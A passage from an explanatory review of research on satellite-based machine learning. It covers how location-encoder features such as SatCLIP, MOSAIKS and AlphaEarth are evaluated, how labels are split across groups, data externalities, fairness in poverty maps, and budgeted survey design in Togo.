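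Results were much weaker on continents that the team left out when fitting the prediction models. For Asia, SatCLIP's R² was 0.63 to 0.75 for air temperature and about 0.47 for elevation. For Africa, R² was below zero for both, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the African average, and only 0.18 for population density. The coarser version of SatCLIP was still best or tied for best in 8 of the 14 tests. MOSAIKS features did better at recognizing biomes such as desert or rainforest, with 50% accuracy in Africa against SatCLIP's 36%. One likely reason is that an image of an African desert resembles images of deserts elsewhere, whatever its coordinates.

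### Where should the test points be?

Rolf (2023) examines the gap between these two kinds of test in a solo paper, *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*, and explains that random test points inflate scores because nearby places tend to have similar values. The usual remedy is to keep test points at a distance from training points, by holding out whole blocks or leaving a buffer around each test point.

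Researchers disagree about this remedy. Rolf quotes one team calling it "essential in preventing overoptimistic model performance" and another saying that it has no theoretical basis as a way to judge a map's accuracy. Rolf argues both can be right because they are answering different questions. Suppose an aid agency has surveyed villages all over a country and wants to fill the gaps between them. Blocked tests would make the model predict over longer distances than it will in use, so they could understate its accuracy. If the agency wants to use the model in a neighboring country, random test points would probably overstate its accuracy.

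The best way to measure a finished map's accuracy is to test it on a new sample in which every location had a known chance of selection. Few studies have such a sample. Most use existing data, which cluster around research sites in a small number of countries. In that case, Rolf asks researchers to say which kinds of performance they can't measure, and to compare their model with one that uses only location. That comparison matters for SatCLIP because, in the ordinary test, raw coordinates alone predicted air temperature with an R² of 0.82, while SatCLIP's R² was 0.91.

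A model can also score well worldwide but do poorly in the place a user cares about. In *Contrasting local and global modeling with machine learning and satellite data* (2024), Rolf, Gordon, Tambe and Davies mapped tree height in the Karingani Game Reserve in Mozambique. Small models trained only on data from the reserve beat both the published global maps and large models trained first on global data and then on the local data. The study covers one reserve and one quantity, but it gives reason not to assume that progress on global maps will help everywhere.

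### How much do the features contain?

Rolf's recent work with Arjun Rao includes the study of added inputs described earlier and a way to judge location encoders without labels. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations*, Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues (2025) studied the features' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways they vary. A thread in a room lies in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number can specify any position along it. Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension of features by counting how many other points lie within a given distance of a point. If doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbors, the dimension is about 2, and if it gives eight times as many, the dimension is about 3.

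The encoders they studied produce 256 or 512 features per location, but their intrinsic dimension was mostly between 2 and 10. Encoders with a higher intrinsic dimension tended to give better predictions, but inside a model trained for one task, a lower dimension went with better results. This makes sense if general-purpose features should hold many kinds of information and a model for one task should discard what it doesn't need.

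Maps of the dimension also exposed flaws. GeoCLIP's dimension was highest in the United States and western Europe, where most of its training photographs came from, and SatCLIP's map showed faint ripples left by the spherical harmonics. In *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders*, Cao and Mai (2026) later found another kind of distortion. Among points within a kilometer of a site, they compared the 40 nearest with the 40 whose features were most similar to the site's. Across 13 versions of five encoders, including SatCLIP, the typical overlap was only 57.5% to 87.5%.

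The main difficulty with using intrinsic dimension to measure quality is that the estimates depend on the method, enough to reverse the ranking of two encoders. Methods based on distances give 2.0 to 2.4 for SatCLIP and 11 to 13 for GeoCLIP, while a method based on angles gives 8.1 for SatCLIP and 7.7 for GeoCLIP. Rao and colleagues used the angle method to link the dimension of an encoder's features to accuracy, arguing that this method is less sensitive to local irregularities.

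### MOSAIKS and SatCLIP beside newer features

Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth, released in 2025, provides 64 features for every 10-meter square of land, with a new set each year. SatCLIP has only one fixed set of features per location, so *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) predicts that it will do poorly where the land changes, such as on farms.

van der Plas, Bakermans and colleagues (2026), in *Better Together*, compared the two using simple linear models. One of the team, Marc Rußwurm, also worked on SatCLIP. The R² values were:

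| Task | AlphaEarth | SatCLIP | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Land cover | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Biomass | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Distance to a road | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Population density | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

AlphaEarth beat SatCLIP on everything except distance to a road, where they tied, and it also identified crops more accurately. Adding SatCLIP to AlphaEarth still improved predictions for climate, land cover and roads, so SatCLIP holds some information that AlphaEarth lacks. SatCLIP's score of 0.03 for population density is far below the 0.82 in its own paper, which used different population data and more flexible models. The test points were random, so these scores are weak evidence of how well either would work in regions without training data.

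MOSAIKS was not in that comparison, but it did worse than SatCLIP on worldwide tasks in other tests. In *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Implicit Earth Embeddings via Location Tying* (2026), the R² for elevation with 243 labels was 0.57 for SatCLIP and 0.04 for MOSAIKS. With 3,125 labels, R² rose to 0.80 for SatCLIP and 0.41 for MOSAIKS.

Lange and Mac Aodha (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Location Encoding Methods for Species Distribution Modelling*, independently tested how well SatCLIP and MOSAIKS predict where animals and plants live. They scored predictions by average precision, which is 1 when a model ranks every place where a species lives above every place where it doesn't. Across 3,052 species worldwide, the best score was 0.77 with SatCLIP and 0.57 with MOSAIKS, though they used only 512 MOSAIKS features, a quarter of the number in the original global test. Simply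 ranking places by their distance to the nearest known sighting scored 0.75.

They held out blocks of land in the UK and California, as Rolf recommends for models meant for new areas. With the same type of model, the three sets of features scored almost equally in the UK, from 0.68 to 0.70. In California, AlphaEarth scored 0.65, SatCLIP 0.60 and MOSAIKS 0.58. AlphaEarth's lead may come partly from its training data, which included species records that could overlap with the test data.

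Lange and Mac Aodha left AlphaEarth out of the worldwide species test because they found it infeasible to download its features for the whole planet. A single year has 64 numbers for each of 1.5 trillion pixels, or almost 100 trillion numbers. This hardly matters for a project that covers one district. The experiments by van der Plas and colleagues, with fewer than 9,000 locations per task, took under ten minutes on a laptop. For worldwide work on a small budget, SatCLIP is more practical because its features come from a network with about a million parameters, which anyone can run on a list of coordinates.

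## How does the choice of training data decide whom a model serves?

A team that downloads ready-made image features still has to collect labels, and where those labels come from affects whom the model serves well. In a well-known example from 2018, the *Gender Shades* audit found that commercial face recognition systems were less accurate for some combinations of race and gender than for others. Companies responded by gathering more data on the groups with lower accuracy, and overall accuracy often rose as well.

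*Representation Matters* (2021), by Rolf, Theodora Worledge, Recht and Jordan, describes this effect mathematically and shows how many labels each group should get. Worledge was a Berkeley undergraduate whom Rolf advised.

### The best split of a fixed number of labels

The paper models a group's error like this:

error for group g ≈ σ_g² ÷ n_g^p + τ_g² ÷ n^q + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of labels from the group and n is the total from all groups. Only the group's own labels reduce the first term, while labels from any group reduce the second. The third term is error that no amount of data removes. The exponents p and q control how quickly extra labels reduce error. For example, income might rise with schooling at the same rate in two regions but start from a different level in each. Labels from both regions help a model learn the rate, but only a region's own labels help it learn that region's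 starting level.

The error for the whole population is the average of the group errors, weighted by each group's share of the population, γ_g. If a team can afford n labels, the way it divides them affects only the first term. At the best split, one more label reduces the weighted total by the same amount in every group, since otherwise moving a label from one group to another would help. It follows that group g should get this share of the labels:

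α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) ÷ (sum of the same expression over all groups)

Suppose a team has 1,000 labels for two groups that make up 90% and 10% of the population. If σ is 1 for both groups and p is 1/2, each group's error term is 1/√n_g.

| Labels (large group / small group) | Error term, large group | Error term, small group | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.0400 |
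| 812 / 188 | 0.035 | 0.073 | 0.0389 |
| 500 / 500 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.0447 |

The formula gives the small group 188 labels, compared with 100 if labels matched population shares. At the 900/100 split, an extra label from the small group reduces the weighted total three times as much as one from the large group. Moving to the best split lowers the small group's error term by 27% and the weighted total by about 3%. If the small group were harder to predict, with σ² twice as large, the formula would give it 268 labels.

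Rolf and colleagues prove that when σ and p are the same for every group, any group of average size or smaller should get at least its population share of the training data. This counters the idea that neglecting a small group is a sensible way to get good average accuracy.

### Tests on five datasets

The team tested these ideas on photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews from Goodreads, records of online courses, and census data on income. In each case they kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share of it from 0 to 100 percent.

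Average error changed little over a wide middle range of group shares in the training data, even where the error for each group changed a lot. It rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when less than 20% of the skin images came from patients aged 55 or over. A designer can therefore often help the worse-served group without raising the average error much.

A cheaper option is to keep the existing data and give more weight to examples from the under-represented group. The added weight helped most when a group was almost absent, but it made little difference on the course and income data and made predictions worse on the book reviews. When a group has only a few examples, heavy weights make the model depend on their accidental details. Training the model to minimize the error of whichever group is worst off did better on the two image datasets. Both methods helped less once the training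 data had a good mix of groups.

The error formula matched the broad trends, but the fitted values of p weaken the case for a general rule. They were 0.47 and 0.54 for the photographs, close to the 1/2 in the example, but no higher than 0.21 for any group in the other datasets. They also differed between groups, but the proof of the best split assumes a single p. When p is low, the best split is close to the population shares. If p were 0.07, roughly the value for reviews of history books, the small group in the example would get only 114 labels.

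*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) investigates why the mix of groups in training data matters much more for some tasks than for others. It proposes predicting the effect from how separable the groups are in the model's internal features, and reports that this fits results across a range of datasets and models. It rejects the assumption that more data always helps a group that is under-represented or badly served.

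Rolf and colleagues also tried using a small pilot sample to plan a larger one. They fitted the formula to 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews from Goodreads, then chose the mix with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. On average, this mix did better for that genre than equal shares or population shares, without raising the overall error. But a real survey team would have only one pilot, and the recommendations varied widely between pilots. When the new dataset was eight times the size of the pilot, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilots.

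The skin images came from several medical studies, and leaving one study out of the training data improved performance on the others, which the formula doesn't allow. That study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its images were benign. The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. On the other studies, AUROC was 0.890 with SONIC in the training data and 0.905 without it.

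### When extra data makes a group worse off

Adding labels can increase some people's error, although it never does in the formula. *Striving for data-model efficiency* (Rolf, Packer and colleagues, 2022) studies such cases and defines a negative data externality as a rise in a group's expected error when a team adds randomly chosen training data from some source.

Adding data from one group can make a model less accurate for another, and one cause is a model too simple to fit both. Suppose a model can learn only one number for everyone, the average of its labels, and the right number for group B is 2 higher than for group A. Labels within each group have a variance of 100. With 25 labels from A, the expected squared error for A is 100/25 = 4. Adding 25 labels from B halves the random error to 2 but moves the average by 1, so the total is 2 + 1² = 3, and group A benefits. With 100 labels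 from A, the error is 1, and adding 100 labels from B raises it to 0.5 + 1² = 1.5, so group A loses.

The other cause is noisy data. Even if the same rule holds for both groups, a moderate number of unreliable labels from B can make predictions for A worse, while a very large number makes them better. The remedy for a model that is too simple is to let it learn a separate number for each group. With noisy data, it's better to change how much weight each group's labels get, because training separate models would lose the benefit of a large sample from B.

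Experiments on Goodreads reviews fit the first explanation. Adding reviews from another genre lowered accuracy mainly when the model already had plenty of reviews from the genre being tested. The loss was small, and in some cases a moderate number of outside reviews gave the best result.

Rolf and colleagues tested whether larger models, which can learn more distinctions, would reduce the harm from extra data. They trained small language models to detect toxic online comments. Adding layers sometimes increased the harm for comments about women and about Muslims, even though deeper models tended to be more accurate overall. The models were miniature versions of BERT, so the results are weak evidence about today's much larger models.

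A team that finds an externality can also correct it by training a second model on the subset of data that works best for the affected group. The team uses this model for that group alone and keeps the original for everyone else. The group's predictions improve by at least as much as the extra data had worsened them, and everyone else's stay the same. This works only if the system has each person's group label when it makes a prediction.

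### Who would miss out on aid?

In *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023), Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock examined a use of SatML in which errors could deprive people of money or food. They used MOSAIKS features and survey data to predict wealth in Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country they trained a model on 75% of places, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits.

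R² ranged from 0.47 to 0.70 across the countries. The team also measured rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts places in the right order from poor to rich. It was 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, but 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. In every country, the model ranked places clearly less well within at least one of these groups than across the country as a whole.

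This is probably because the models get much of their accuracy from distinguishing towns from countryside. Towns are richer on average, so this produces a good national score, but it doesn't help an agency find the poorest neighborhoods in a city. In simulated aid programs for the poorest fifth of places, the maps correctly identified 54% to 71% of those places in nationwide programs, 46% to 65% in urban-only programs, and 38% to 73% in rural-only programs.

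The maps also changed how much aid went to each group. In eight countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have under the survey data. Predictions tend toward the average, so poor rural places looked richer than they were. In the United States and the Philippines, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much, apparently because the model mistook poor urban places for rich ones. To test whether any inaccurate measure would have had the same effect, Aiken and colleagues added random errors of similar size to the true wealth figures. In those two countries, the random errors shifted aid away from rural areas, so the bias there came from the satellite predictions.

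They tried two remedies. The first shifts all urban predictions and all rural predictions by separate amounts, so that each group's average matches the training data. This often brought the aid shares closer to the correct ones, but it could make the error worse in the United States and the Philippines, and in Mexico it created a bias toward rural areas. The second sets a separate cutoff for each group, so that each gets the share of aid the training surveys imply. This worked in all ten countries if the agency knew which places were urban. When the team had to predict that from images too, neither remedy helped much.

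Both remedies also leave the ranking of places within each group unchanged, so they can correct how much aid goes to cities without improving the choice of neighborhoods within them. More labels may not help if the image features contain little information about urban poverty. Aiken and colleagues suggest adding other sources, such as mobile phone data.

### Choosing survey sites on a budget

Togo's agriculture ministry surveys about 2,000 households a year and wants to use the answers to train a model that maps farming across the country. The ministry planned to add households to its next survey for this purpose, but remote areas cost more to reach. *Mapping on a Budget*, by Betti, Rolf and five colleagues, including three at the Togo Data Lab, is about where to choose those extra households.

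The ideal choice is the set of sites that gives the most accurate map for the money. No one can calculate this in advance, because accuracy depends on labels that the ministry hasn't collected yet. The team therefore ranks possible surveys by a proxy score:

U = −λ × (sum over groups of γ_g ÷ √n_g) − (1 − λ) ÷ √n

This is a simplified version of the 2021 error formula, with both exponents set to 1/2. At λ = 0 only the size of the dataset counts, and at λ = 1 only its coverage of the groups counts. (A misprint in the 2025 preprint gives λ = 1 as the size-only case; the version published in 2026 corrects it.) The main results use λ = 0.5.

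A computer then looks for the highest-scoring survey that the budget allows. At λ = 1, the earlier example with groups of 90% and 10% would again give 812 and 188 labels if all labels cost the same. If labels from the small group cost twice as much, the same budget would buy about 774 labels from the large group and 113 from the small one, which would still give the small group almost 13% of the labels.

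The team grouped places by administrative region or by how similar they look in satellite images, and in the United States also by land cover. To test the score, they drew many training sets for predicting US population density and compared each set's score with the R² it produced. Among randomly drawn sets, size alone predicted the R² ranking almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.96. When they mixed random sets with clustered ones and ones drawn mostly from near cities, the correlation was 0.38 for size. For the score, it was 0.35 using administrative groups, 0.51 using image groups and 0.54 using land cover.

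The main experiments simulated adding sites to an existing survey. In Togo, the starting sample had 500 points from two of the country's five regions, and sites in the other three cost more to add. The default method adds sites in the regions already sampled, the "cheapest" method adds as many sites as the budget allows, and the random method selects sites without regard to cost. The table shows average R², plus or minus one standard deviation over ten runs, with budgets in simulated units of cost.

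| Task and budget | Default | Cheapest | Random | Administrative groups | Image groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Togo soil, 1,000 | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.13 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
| India consumption, 1,000 | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.27 | 0.18 ± 0.06 |
| India consumption, 2,000 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.29 ± 0.06 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.28 ± 0.02 |
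| US population, 50 | 0.25 ± 0.19 | −0.21 ± 0.60 | 0.20 ± 0.16 | 0.10 ± 0.34 | 0.10 ± 0.30 |
| US tree cover, 500 | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |

Across 16 combinations of task and budget, a version of the group-based method had the highest average in 13 and tied with random sites in another. Random sites did best in India at a budget of 1,000, and the default did best for US population at a budget of 50. Many of the spreads overlap, as they do for random sites and image groups in Togo. The count also overstates the group-based method's advantage, because each test included two or three versions of it and the best version changed from task to task, while a survey team has to choose one before it sees any results.

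The evidence is stronger for spreading sites out than for any particular way of doing it. In Togo, random sites beat the cheapest ones at every budget, even though random sites yield fewer labels for the same money. At a budget of 500, the cheapest sites gave an average R² of 0.06, compared with 0.09 before the team added any data, though the spreads were wide. Image groups also gave more consistent results in Togo. At a budget of 1,000, their standard deviation was 0.01, compared with 0.05 for random sites, which matters to a ministry that will run the survey only once.

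Betti and colleagues recommend image groups for Togo, but advise checking the chosen sites with the ministry and running trials on related data first. The test predicted soil pH, which the annual survey doesn't measure, and the best R² was 0.23, too low for a good map. The gains also shrank as the extra cost of reaching new regions rose. The paper, published in March 2026, still describes the expanded survey as a future one, so the evidence for the method comes from simulations.

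### What label counts leave out

All of this work measures representation by counting labels, and Rolf devotes a chapter of the dissertation to the limits of this approach. Labels can be wrong in ways that differ between groups. If a wealth survey asks about cars and televisions but not cattle, herding families will look poorer than they are, and surveying more of them would not correct the model's error. The groups can also be poorly defined, since categories such as race and gender vary between cultures and over time.

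*Survey Protocol Cards for Crop Maps* simulated errors in crop survey data from Europe and Zambia. Recording the wrong crop reduced a standard accuracy score by up to 99%, while misplacing fields by 30 meters reduced it by 4%. A team with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from checking crop labels than from adding sites.

Training a model on accurate labels can still perpetuate past injustice. Rolf gives the example of using the surrounding neighborhood to predict house prices. Including this information may improve accuracy on existing data, but it could push prices down further in neighborhoods that buyers and lenders have long undervalued.

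Rolf also warns that collecting more data is "not a panacea", and quotes Borgman's remark that "having the right data is usually better than having more data". Efforts to collect data on one group can expose its members to surveillance or bypass their consent, and people may lose any say over how others use their data. Rolf gives the example of diabetes records from the Pima, a Native American people, which became a standard benchmark in machine learning and lost almost all connection to the community they came from.

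*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* warns of the opposite danger, that organizations will justify not investing in data on marginalized groups by citing evidence that balance sometimes makes no difference. It recommends that organizations report how uncertain such findings are and ask experts in the field whether the explanation makes sense.
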